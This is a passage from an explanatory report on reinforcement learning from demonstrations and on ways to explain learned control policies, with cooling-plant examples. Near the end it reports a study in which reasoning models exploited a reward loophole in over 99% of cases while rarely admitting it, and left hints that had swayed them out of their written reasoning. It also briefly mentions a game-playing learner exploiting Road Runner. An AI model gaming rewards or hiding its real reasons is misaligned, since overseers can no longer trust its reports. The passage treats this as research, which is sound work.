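where a_E is the expert's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the network gives 42 °F a value of 5.0 and 44 °F a value of 4.5. Adding the margin to 44 °F makes 5.3, so the loss is 0.3. It falls to zero once the expert's choice leads by 0.8. Nobody knows that 44 °F is really worse, but the margin keeps untested actions from looking better than tested ones until the program can try them.

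The program first trains on the demonstrations alone, combining the margin loss with ordinary Q-value updates. Without those updates, it would copy the expert but have no consistent values to improve on later. Then it starts to play and stores its own experience alongside the demonstrations. When its memory is full, it overwrites its own oldest steps but never the expert's. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrated steps, so the program is free to choose its own actions in other situations.

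DQfD learned from demonstrations by one person, who played each of 42 games between three and twelve times. Over the first million steps, it scored higher in 41 of the games than a similar algorithm without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. A cooling plant that makes one decision every five minutes would need almost 800 years to take that many steps.

DQfD beat the player's best demonstration in 14 games but fell short of the worst one in 13. Copying alone did worse than the player in every game.

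Hester and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that put the demonstrations into the program's memory without a margin loss. Both did worse than DQfD in the two games compared, but newer algorithms have returned to the simpler approach. RLPD, published in 2023, has no imitation loss and no pretraining. Luo, Xu and colleagues explain that it draws half of each training batch from earlier data and half from the program's own recent experience. With 2,000 demonstrated steps and 20,000 of its own, the program sees each demonstrated step ten times as often as each of its own. RLPD also normalises the layers of its value network, which limits how large the values of untried actions can grow.

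### Why performance can fall when practice begins

Many algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how good each action is, and training uses these estimates to shift the actor towards better actions. Copying an expert trains only the actor.

Uchendu and colleagues demonstrated the danger. They trained a policy to a medium level of performance, then kept the actor but replaced its critic with an untrained one. Performance declined when training resumed, because the new critic's value estimates were essentially random and moved the actor away from what it had learned. In a cooling plant, such a critic might happen to assign a high value to 50 °F water, and a policy that had copied a competent engineer would start to supply it.

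Performance can still fall, for a different reason, when the critic is also trained on old data. Some methods deliberately set the values of untried actions low, which can make the estimates for the whole plant too low. Suppose the old controller's way of running the plant is worth 100, but the critic estimates it at 60. During practice, the program tries a worse way and finds that it is worth 75. The policy switches to the worse way because 75 is more than 60, and it recovers only after learning that the old way is worth 100.

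Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL, 2023) addresses this by not pushing estimates below the return the old controller achieved. In the example, the critic would keep its estimate for the old way at about 100, so 75 would no longer look attractive.

Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL, 2024) discards the old data. It runs the pretrained policy unchanged for a few thousand steps, then trains both the policy and the critic on that new experience. This lets the critic adjust to the policy's actual results before it starts to change the policy. The BCOOLER team also discarded its old logs, though for a different reason.

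For an owner, these remedies matter as much as the quality of the demonstrations, because a real plant that starts training in July cannot tolerate a fortnight of poor performance the way a simulator can.

### An hour or two with a robot

Robots provide the best recent evidence, because researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times and count the successes. HIL-SERL, the system that Luo, Xu and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, combines RLPD with live corrections. For each new task:

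1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier trained on these then supplies the reward, which is positive for completing the task and zero otherwise.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The system adds each correction to the demonstrations, and the person intervenes less as the robot improves.

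The tasks included inserting memory into a computer, assembling a car dashboard with two arms and knocking a block out of a tower with a whip. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test runs of each individual task, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Policies that imitated people averaged a 49.7% success rate and 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. For most tasks, these policies had as many practice runs as HIL-SERL and roughly as many corrections, so the difference comes largely from learning by reward.

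Three tasks show what the human data contributed.

| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 20–30 demonstrations and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting memory | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling the dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without human data, the robot never succeeded, as the example of the 20 choices suggests. Demonstrations were enough for flipping but not for the dashboard, even when the robot had several times as many. The researchers did not test corrections without demonstrations, so the results do not show whether a robot that receives corrections also needs demonstrations.

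Corrections can also distort the critic's estimates. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task for the robot, because the critic then overestimates the value of the situations that led up to the takeover, and training can become unstable. Short corrections followed by unassisted practice worked better.

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) objects that such systems have to learn the entire task by reinforcement learning and do not explicitly handle changes in the camera images. A factory that changes its lighting might have to repeat some of the training.

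### Replacing the person who watches

AutoSERL, from July 2026, automates the corrections by using its only demonstration as a path to follow. A window slides along the recording as the robot moves, and if the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the program steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck against an object, the program moves it to a safe point on the path and replays the next part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes a run with fewer than ten such interventions, the program permanently stops intervening.

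Liu, Yu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a person to correct it. They measured the training time each needed to succeed in 50 out of 50 tests.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
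| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The results are also evidence for HIL-SERL, because a different group got it to work on different tasks. They suggest that corrections matter more than the number of demonstrations. An earlier system with 20 demonstrations and no corrections failed all 50 tests on four of the six tasks, after as much training as AutoSERL.

However, the objects started in the same place every time, so one recording covered most of what could happen. HIL-SERL's original tests, by contrast, varied the starting position. In a separate test, Liu, Yu and colleagues varied the position of the power plug by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still did better than the system without corrections. They acknowledge that one recording gives too little information for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

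Automatic corrections needed safeguards. When the researchers removed the mechanism that freed a stuck robot but kept the sliding window, AutoSERL did worse than with no corrections at all, because the window sometimes steered the robot into awkward positions and left it there. When they let the interventions continue to the end of training on the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.

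AutoSERL still needs a person to record the demonstration, pick the two recovery points on it and label each practice run as a success or a failure. HIL-SERL uses a classifier for the labels. AutoSERL therefore frees the person from steering, but they still have to do some watching to label the runs.

### Practice after tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations

The robotics company Physical Intelligence works on a much larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, started with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They had trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. They then improved it on laundry, coffee-making and box assembly with a method called RECAP, which works in rounds:

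1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert operator who can take over, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The program compares predictions before and after each action. If the network expected 100 more steps, and ten steps later it expects 80 instead of 90, the action gained ten steps.
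4. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, with a label that tells them apart. In use, it receives the label for good actions.

The program labels every human correction as good, whatever the network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but add that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent corrections. They found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and left finer points, such as speed, to practice.

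Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the harder laundry task and on making espresso. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Even without human corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised successes per hour by 50% for folding T-shirts and shorts. In a stricter test, the policy at first often left a shirt's collar facing down, but two rounds of 600 attempts raised its success rate to 97% without new demonstrations or corrections.

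Box assembly needed more help. Each round contained 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Successes per hour fell after the first round, so a team with money for only one round would have concluded that practice made the robot slower. After the second round, the rate rose to about twice the original.

The three systems ask for human time in different forms.

| System | Before practice | During practice |
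|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | About 5 minutes of reward examples; 20–30 demonstrations | A person watches for 1 to 2.5 hours, or 6 for the hardest task |
| AutoSERL | 1 demonstration; 2 recovery points | A person labels each run for 8 to 45 minutes |
| π*0.6 | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, shared among many tasks; more for each task | People label, reset and sometimes correct hundreds of attempts per round |

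Amin and colleagues count attempts rather than hours. A box attempt may take up to ten minutes, so 960 attempts could occupy a robot for as much as 160 hours per round, including 60 hours with an operator ready to intervene. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which also starts from 20 demonstrations and live corrections, includes human intervention in its performance measures. This is good practice because a method that learns in half the time but needs twice as many corrections may not save any work.

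These times do not apply to a slow plant. At BCOOLER's pace of one decision every five minutes, the 19,500 steps of the drawer task would take 68 days. A person can watch a robot for an afternoon but not a chiller for two months, so a plant has to rely more on its first policy and on written constraints.

### Does expert data limit the result?

The robot results suggest that starting from an expert's habits does not strictly limit a program to them. AutoSERL learned to insert a plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99. Its reward has no term for speed, but its discount factor of 0.97 makes a success after 54 steps worth about four times as much as one after 99. Discounting therefore favoured faster insertions, and the program had enough practice to find a faster method than the one it was shown.

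Results seem to depend on how firmly an algorithm holds a policy to the demonstrations. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested DAPG, a method that keeps pulling the policy towards the expert's actions. With 200 demonstrations it averaged 33% over the three tasks in the table above, about the same as cloning at 31%. Their own method averaged 49% when it also had 200 demonstrations and no corrections, which is the fairer comparison. Its advantage came from the memory-insertion and flipping tasks. On the dashboard task, DAPG scored 18% and their method 0%.

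Luo, Xu and colleagues mapped where the robot went during training and found that its movements gradually concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. The robot became faster and more reliable at roughly the expert's way of doing the task. If a completely different way were better, a policy trained like this might never find it.

A program that does depart from the expert's approach may not please its owner. Hester and colleagues note that learners in Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that looks nothing like human play. This is the same game in which a learner got itself caught so that it could repeat an easy level.

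The best-known case for leaving experts out comes from Go. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the developers of AlphaGo first trained a network to predict expert moves, then used it to initialise the network they improved by reinforcement learning. Hester and colleagues put the data at 30 million expert actions. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games and started from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

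That score does not isolate the effect of the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and used search better during training. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used much the same learning method, though it started from human games and kept some hand-written features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Human games were clearly unnecessary, but it is less certain whether they held Master back.

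Go also avoids the problem of the 20 choices. When a program plays against itself, every game has a winner, so even random play produces a useful reward. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator. A cooling plant has no equally weak opponent to learn against, and it cannot be run at high speed.

More recently, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models trained to reason, both built on the same base model. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the required format. Before using reinforcement learning on R1, it trained the base model on thousands of worked solutions, many of them generated by models and then tidied up by people.

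R1-Zero's base model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could solve about 16% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, 16 attempts at a problem of average difficulty would include at least one success about 93% of the time. The reward was therefore common enough to learn from, unlike the one-in-a-million reward in the example. Reinforcement learning raised the score to about 78%.

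DeepSeek's later account in *Nature* (2025) reports that the model solved 59% of the same problems after the first supervised stage of R1's training and 74% after reinforcement learning, still slightly below R1-Zero. R1 reached about 80% only after a further round of supervised training and reinforcement learning, so the small set of worked solutions did not by itself lead to better mathematics.

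The supervised stage did improve other things, raising the score on a test of following instructions from about 47% to 72%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer. Its reward did not include readability, so practice did not encourage it. The worked solutions demonstrated this missing preference, much as an engineer showing how to run a plant may also show, without saying so, that she never starts two chillers at once.

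## Ways to explain a learned policy

An explanation gives a person information about why a policy acts as it does or what it will do next. A performance report may show that the cooling plant used 9% less energy last month, which could be all the head of facilities wants to know, but it gives no reason for any decision. An interpretable policy, such as a short list of rules, needs no separate explanation because an engineer can work out each decision from the rules.

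A justification made up afterwards is harder to recognise, because it gives a reason that sounds right but played no part in producing the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a method in which people write an explanation for each recorded action and a program learns to produce similar ones. These explanations may be easy to follow, but they reflect what a person would have said about the action, not what the policy computed.

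Different explanation methods suit different questions. A technician who finds the second chiller running at six in the morning might ask why it is on, why the program didn't run the first chiller harder instead, what the program will do over the next few hours, and when it will get this wrong.

| Method | What goes in | What a program computes | What the owner sees | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
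| Feature attribution | The policy and its readings | How much each reading changed the action | A bar for each reading | Why this action? |
| Reward decomposition | A separate estimate for each part of the reward | The difference between two actions on each part | A bar for each aim | Why not another? |
| Counterfactual outcome | The policy and a simulator | What follows each of two actions | Two runs side by side | Why not another? |
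| Summary | Many simulated or recorded runs | How much is at stake in each situation | A handful of clips | What will it do? |
| Conversion | The policy's choices in many situations | A small tree or program that makes similar choices | Rules | What will it do? |

None of these methods is designed mainly to predict failure. Few works explain a particular sequence of events: Saulières counts only 13, compared with 176 that explain a whole policy and 90 that explain single actions. An owner who wants to know why a particular night went badly therefore has the fewest methods to choose from.

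The choice of explanation also depends on the audience. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend summaries of the whole policy for domain experts who are judging whether it is ready to deploy. They recommend short explanations that don't distract the people who work with the policy once it is running.

### Which readings changed the action

Feature attribution divides the credit for an action among the policy's inputs. One version changes each reading very slightly and measures how much the action changes. In symbols, the score of reading j is

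|∂π(s) / ∂s_j|

where π(s) is the action in state s and s_j is the reading. This score, the size of the gradient, can miss an important reading. Suppose the policy is running every chiller because it is 38 °C outside. At 37.9 °C it would still run every chiller, so outdoor temperature scores zero although the heat is the reason they are all on.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compares the actual readings with a reference, such as an average day. Suppose the policy runs the plant at 40% of capacity on an average day and at 90% today. If only the outdoor temperature changed to today's value, the policy would choose 60%; if only occupancy changed, it would choose 50%. Temperature therefore adds 20 points if it changes first and 40 if it changes second, an average of 30. Occupancy adds 10 points if it changes first and 30 if it changes second, an average of 20, and the two averages add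 up to the full 50-point rise.

With more readings, SHAP averages over every order in which they could change. BCOOLER's 50 measurements allow about 10^15 combinations of changed and unchanged readings, so a program would have to estimate the average from a sample. Some combinations, such as a heatwave with cold air in the cooling towers, could never occur in a real plant. The result also depends on the reference. If the reference were another hot day, today's temperature would get almost no credit.

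### Compressed air in a tool factory

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of attribution to a policy that controls a factory's compressed-air supply. Three 30 kW compressors, one of which can only switch on and off, feed a system that holds about 5 m³ of air. The pressure must stay at or below 8 bar. The policy receives the pressure, the load on each compressor and a short forecast of demand, and sets the compressors' output.

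The researchers trained the policy in a simulator built with measurements from the factory. On one representative day of factory data, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, because it kept the pressure lower. They then computed three kinds of explanation:

1. For response curves, they fixed the pressure at one of five values, raised the forecast demand step by step and plotted the output the policy chose.
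2. They averaged the gradients over 800 random states.
3. They averaged SHAP values over 120 random states, then calculated them separately for nine combinations of low, normal and high pressure with forecasts of no, medium and full demand. They also followed the values over time as pressure or demand changed.

The researchers checked these results against physics by judging for themselves whether each one made sense. At lower pressures, the policy's output rose with demand. With three compressors it rose in steps, as one would expect if the policy brings in one machine after another. Two SHAP results for a forecast of full demand were also what a compressor engineer would expect. At maximum pressure, SHAP attributed +3.5 to the forecast and −5.6 to the pressure, and the output was below the reference. At minimum pressure, it again attributed +3.5 to the forecast but +5.3 to the pressure,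 and the output was well above the reference.

Bezold and colleagues also conclude that the policy anticipates future demand. It does respond to the forecast, but the forecast extended at most 25 seconds ahead, in five-second steps.

Pressure was the most important input under both attribution methods, but the results for the other readings differed more. With three compressors and a single forecast value, the forecast was 99% as important as the pressure according to SHAP and 54% according to the gradients. With three forecast values, one compressor's load was 28% as important as the pressure according to SHAP and 8% according to the gradients. Bezold and colleagues describe the overall agreement as high, which is fair for the ranking. But an engineer who wanted to know how a faulty forecast would affect the plant would get rather different impressions from the two charts, though both could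 be correct because the methods measure different things.

Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a policy that had barely begun training. A compressor's load ranked as the most influential reading, ahead of pressure and forecast. They infer that explanations are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. But the policy may have been responding to the wrong reading, in which case the explanation was accurate and a useful warning. If researchers dismiss implausible explanations as uninformative, checking explanations against physics can never reveal a faulty policy.

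The study reports no test with operators, and the policy did not control the real factory. It shows that the policy's responses in simulation looked sensible to the people who built it, which is useful but does not establish the paper's claim that this supports deployment in safety-critical plants.

Attributing an action to readings also leaves out what the policy gains from it. The charts show that the policy produces more air when pressure falls, but not how this increases its reward. As printed, the study's reward function penalises pressure above the reference but not below it, so the benefit is not obvious.

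### Splitting an estimate into its parts

Reward decomposition addresses that question. The program learns a separate estimate of future return for each part of the reward, instead of one estimate for the total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses such estimates to explain why a policy prefers one action to another. Suppose the cooling program has to choose between running two chillers (action A) and one (action B).

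| | Energy | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | −40 | −5 | −45 |
| Action B | −30 | −20 | −50 |
| A minus B | −10 | +15 | +5 |

A scores higher because its comfort gain of 15 outweighs its extra energy penalty of 10. The owner would see two bars, one pointing down for energy and a longer one pointing up for comfort.

The figures are the program's estimates of all the future effects of each action, and they may be wrong. If it has wrongly learned that one chiller leaves the top floor hot, the chart will still show +15 for comfort. The owner would then see a sensible reason for a mistake, though a refrigeration engineer might notice the error. BCOOLER's early networks often ignored the settings they were supposed to evaluate, so a chart of their estimates would have shown an extra pump using almost no energy.

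A reward with ten parts would produce ten bars, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose A is better by 15 on comfort, 2 on wear and 1 on noise, and worse by 10 on energy and 1 on water. The disadvantages add up to 11, so comfort alone outweighs them. The explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all the chosen advantages necessary. Here that set is just energy, so the owner sees two bars instead of five.

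Real cases can be just as simple. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a video game in which moving left was better than moving left while firing by 0.396 on one part of the reward and worse by 0.047 on the other.

The separate estimates are useful only if the program learns them consistently. An older method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each estimate as if the program would choose all later actions to maximize that part of the reward alone. Suppose that at the next step running one chiller would score −20 for energy and −30 for comfort, while running three would score −45 and −2. HRA would use the energy score for one chiller and the comfort score for three, which add up to −22, a total no action can achieve. The method Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend first finds the action with the best total, which is running three chillers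 at −47, and then updates both estimates for that action. They prove that, under standard conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values when the program can store each one in a table.

One test of the methods used a small grid world where the correct values could be calculated exactly. The program trained with HRA stopped next to a treasure and repeatedly walked into a wall, because waiting looked better than taking the treasure and ending the run. Its estimate for gold was calculated as if it could still fetch some gold, and its estimate for treasure as if it could still take the treasure. Separate bars for the two estimates showed this contradiction, but they did not show what the policy would really earn.

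*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later used HRA in a driving simulation and checked that the program learned about as well as without decomposition. This check is not enough to show that HRA's separate estimates are correct, because Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that they can be wrong even when the policy performs well.

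Decomposition can also show engineers the effect of a shaping reward. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues made separate estimates for the crash penalty, the landing bonus, two kinds of fuel and four shaping rewards. For a heating plant, a bar for the storage-tank bonus could show that a policy was filling the tank because of the bonus. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) adds to each bar a saliency map, which shows the parts of the input that most affected that estimate.

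A program can also divide its estimates of future reward by time, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) shows how to divide them by both time and type of reward. For overnight cooling, a single energy bar would show only a small net saving. A chart divided by time would show extra energy use tonight and a saving around noon tomorrow. The head of facilities could then check the meter tomorrow to see whether the saving occurred.

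### Alternative futures and selected moments

Some people will find two recordings easier to compare than two sets of bars. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, developed a method called COViz for a simulated car on a motorway:

1. At each step, the program notes the policy's preferred action and its second choice.
2. It forces the second choice, then lets the policy drive normally for seven steps.
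3. It returns the simulation to the original moment and continues with the preferred action.
4. It shows the two futures together, with a red rectangle for where the car would have been.

For the cooling plant, seven fifteen-minute steps would show the next hour and three-quarters after starting with either two chillers or one. The policy could switch the second chiller back on after one step, so the comparison shows only the effect of changing a single decision, rather than the way the plant is run. If the action is a temperature setting, the second choice may differ from the first by only half a degree. Amitai and colleagues note that their method could instead use an action chosen by the person, which would let the technician see the alternative he had in mind.

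No one can rerun a real plant from an earlier time to try a different action, so the alternative future has to come from a simulator. In Darmstadt, an owner who had compared simulated futures would have seen convincing projections of savings that did not occur on the real network.

Nobody can watch every pair of futures either. The team ran 200 simulations and selected four pairs, using this score for the importance of a moment:

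importance = |V(end of chosen run) − V(end of alternative run)|

V is the policy's estimate of the return from that point on. If the chosen run ends in a situation worth −100 and the alternative ends in one worth −130, the importance is 30. If the alternative ends in one worth −101, the importance is 1, and the pair probably won't appear in the summary.

This selection shows an owner the choices that matter most to the policy, but it is poorly suited to finding mistakes. If the policy has never learned that frequent starts damage a compressor, both runs may end at −100 and the score will be zero, however many starts one of them contains. The score also excludes the intermediate steps, so an hour of overheating doesn't count if it ends before the run does.

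An earlier algorithm by the same group, DISAGREEMENTS, compares two policies and shows moments where they would act differently. An owner could compare a learned policy with the rule-based controller in the same way. The refrigeration engineer could then look at any decision on which the two differ, even if it counts as unimportant under the learned policy.

To answer questions about failure, people need to search more widely than a few clips. Saulières recommends statistical model checking, in which a person states a property, such as "the supply water is never above 45 °F for fifteen minutes", and a program tests it in many simulated runs. If the policy broke this rule in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent runs would be only about 5%. The test doesn't explain why a violation occurs, and it covers only the conditions that the simulator can produce, but it checks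 for failures that the policy does not predict.

### Turning a network into rules

Policy distillation copies a neural policy into a simpler form, such as a decision tree. It is behaviour cloning with a network as the expert, and the network can be queried any number of times. VIPER, described in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), builds decision trees by querying the expert in the situations that the learner reaches, as DAgger does. PIRL works in a similar way but produces a short program.

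Laflamme (2024), in *Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, tried a more basic version on gear shifting in a simulated car. She trained a neural policy, recorded its choices in situations sampled evenly from the whole range, and trained a small decision tree on the records. On one driving test, a tree that needed at most three comparisons per decision gave these results:

| Controller | Fuel economy (higher is better) | Speed faults |
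|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | 46.5 | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.9 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.8 | 8 |

The tree has seven thresholds: two for the car's speed, four for the engine's speed and one for the accelerator pedal, so an engineer could check the whole policy in a few minutes. It kept only about 27% of the neural policy's gain in fuel economy over the existing controller, but it followed the prescribed speed without a fault. A slightly larger tree, with up to five comparisons, was the smallest that beat the existing controller on both fuel economy and speed-following in all the driving tests.

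The neural policy was still a useful step, because when Laflamme tried to learn a lookup table directly by reinforcement learning, she never got one that beat the existing controller. But her method depends on having few inputs. Ten possible values for each of BCOOLER's 50 measurements would give 10^50 situations, far too many to sample evenly.

A simple policy cannot copy everything, so it matters where it makes its mistakes. On a mild night, running one pump too many might cost the cooling plant 1 kWh, while failing to start a chiller on a hot afternoon might leave a whole floor too warm. Ordinary cloning gives both mistakes the same weight. Dispoto and colleagues give more weight to choices that affect the return. Their measure is the advantage

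A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in situation s. Training favours actions with a high advantage and also penalises differences from the original policy. It needs only a fixed set of recordings with value estimates, so the original policy need not be available for questions.

The extra weight helped in a balancing task where several of the 100 possible actions had the same effect. In a task where small mistakes did little harm, ordinary cloning did well enough.

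The method comes with a guarantee on what the simpler policy loses, but it is very loose. If J_I is the return of the simple policy and J_E that of the original, then

J_I − J_E ≥ Ā − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

where Ā is the average advantage of the simple policy's choices and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any situation. Suppose each step can earn at most 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. Even if D is only 0.01, the last term is about 50. The formula helps to guide training, but an owner who wants to know what she would give up has to test the simple policy.

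Copying a policy into a readable form can reveal a weakness even when the policy performs well. Dispoto and colleagues trained a complex policy to trade a financial asset, then copied it into a linear one. Roughly, the linear policy bought when there were more offers to buy than to sell at the best price, and sold when there were fewer. This made money in the experiment, which had no transaction costs. A trader who read the rule could see that it might trade too often to be profitable in a real market.

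### When a plausible explanation is wrong

If the decision tree runs the plant, its rules describe exactly how the plant will behave. If the network stays in control and the owner only reads the tree, the tree may describe a different policy from the one running the plant. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the policy chooses actions, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader.

Suppose the network starts the second chiller at one o'clock every afternoon, because afternoons were hot in its training data. A decision tree trained on its choices from one summer might contain the rule "start the second chiller above 28 °C". The refrigeration engineer would approve of the rule, and it would match the network's behaviour on nearly every summer day, but the network would also start the chiller on a cool afternoon in October.

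A tree's fidelity is usually measured by how often it agrees with the network. At one decision every fifteen minutes, 97% agreement still leaves about three disagreements a day, and they could all fall in the hottest hour. Even a policy that only keeps the previous number of chillers running can reach high agreement. A better test would measure agreement separately for the decisions that matter, such as starting and stopping a chiller.

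Fidelity also differs from performance. Saulières lists simplicity, stability and loss in performance among the measures for a substitute policy. Laflamme's tree had fewer speed faults than the network, so the two must have made different choices. That is an advantage if the tree will shift the gears, but as an explanation of the network, the tree leaves out some of the behaviour that caused the faults.

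Changing the inputs gives more direct evidence. In the example, an engineer could give the network a temperature of 32 °C at ten in the morning, then 20 °C at one in the afternoon, and see that its output depends on the time rather than the temperature. Bezold and colleagues' response curves use this method. They plot the policy's actual output, so they are accurate for the inputs they cover, but those are only a small share of the possible states. The SHAP and gradient charts summarise more states but need more interpretation.

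Saulières describes several ways to test an attribution. Atrey and colleagues edited a policy's input images to see whether saliency maps had identified what the policy responded to, and they call such maps "exploratory not explanatory" in their paper's title. Wäldchen and colleagues had a program play Connect Four while seeing only the squares that an attribution method marked as important. If the program can still win, those squares probably contain most of the information it needs. Retzlaff and colleagues suggest comparing a policy's explanations with those of an untrained one, since an explanation that looks the same for both cannot reflect what the policy has learned.

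Of the 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey, only 55 compare their explanations with another method's. An owner choosing between two kinds of chart will therefore often find no evidence about which is more faithful.

### Reasons that a language model writes down

Language models can explain their answers in words, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this working is an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and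 R1's 39%.

The team also used reinforcement learning in settings with a loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its written reasoning included this less than 2% of the time. Both experiments used models from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Written reasoning can still reveal a bad plan, but the absence of a factor from the reasoning is weak evidence that the factor played no part.

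## Whether explanations give people warranted confidence

According to the 2019 paper, owners should understand enough to be confident in deploying a policy. Studies of explanations often call this confidence "trust", but they also use the word for other things that can change independently of it.

| Term | In the cooling plant | How a study can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The head of facilities feels sure that the policy will cope | Ask her for a rating |
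| Reliance | She approves the policy, or the technician leaves it in control | Record what they do |
| Understanding | The refrigeration engineer can describe how the policy chooses and predict its next action | Compare the answers with what the policy does |
| Warranted confidence | She is confident in a good policy and doubtful about a bad one | Show people policies of different quality and compare their judgements |

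Suppose ten building managers each review two policies that save the same amount of electricity. The first is sound, but the second lets the top floor overheat whenever a hot day follows a cool one. After reading only the performance reports, five managers approve each policy. Then they see charts ranking the readings that influence each policy. Both charts put outdoor temperature first, which looks sensible, and eight managers now approve each policy. The managers are more confident in the policies and rely on them more, but they are no better at telling the sound one from the flawed one.

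Suppose they instead watch recordings of each policy handling a hot day after a cool one, and eight approve the first policy and two approve the second. The total is still ten approvals, as with the performance reports alone, but eight of them are now for the policy that should be approved. The difference between the two approval rates is a simple measure of warranted confidence. It was zero with the reports and with the charts, and 60 percentage points with the recordings. A study can measure this difference only if it shows people more than one policy.

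### Describing a policy and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested people's understanding of a learned policy. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was a computer science major or had taken a course in AI. They watched the policy play a strategy game in which a tank repeatedly chose what to attack, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friends.

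At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the tank did. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward-decomposition bars, and a fourth saw both.

Afterwards, participants described in writing how the policy worked. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. The paper's analysis of variance implies a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where covering the four basic ideas earned 100. Scores within each group typically varied by about 31 points, so many people with neither explanation still outscored many people with both.

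The results for prediction were less encouraging. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. At one of these decisions, the tank attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations guessed this, while one with both explanations tried to consider the tank's own health, who was a friend and which enemies were strongest, and chose the wrong target. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved during the session.

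The marking scheme may partly account for the difference. It gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas that the designers wanted the policy to follow, such as maximising its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned that idea, 36 had seen the reward bars, which display predicted scores. Someone can learn from the bars that the policy maximises its score without learning which fort it will attack next.

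The bars did help where the policy's priorities were surprising. The policy attacked enemy tanks only when there was nothing else to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. At one such decision, 77% of participants predicted the policy's choice wrongly, and most of those who were right had seen the bars.

The bars also revealed a fault in the estimates. During training, the tank had sometimes attacked at random to explore, and had hit its friends. The estimates still included penalties for this after the random attacks had stopped, so the bars showed heavy losses from damage to friends even when the tank was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed, about one in eight of those who saw the bars. People who saw the bars reported a significantly higher mental workload than those who saw only saliency maps.

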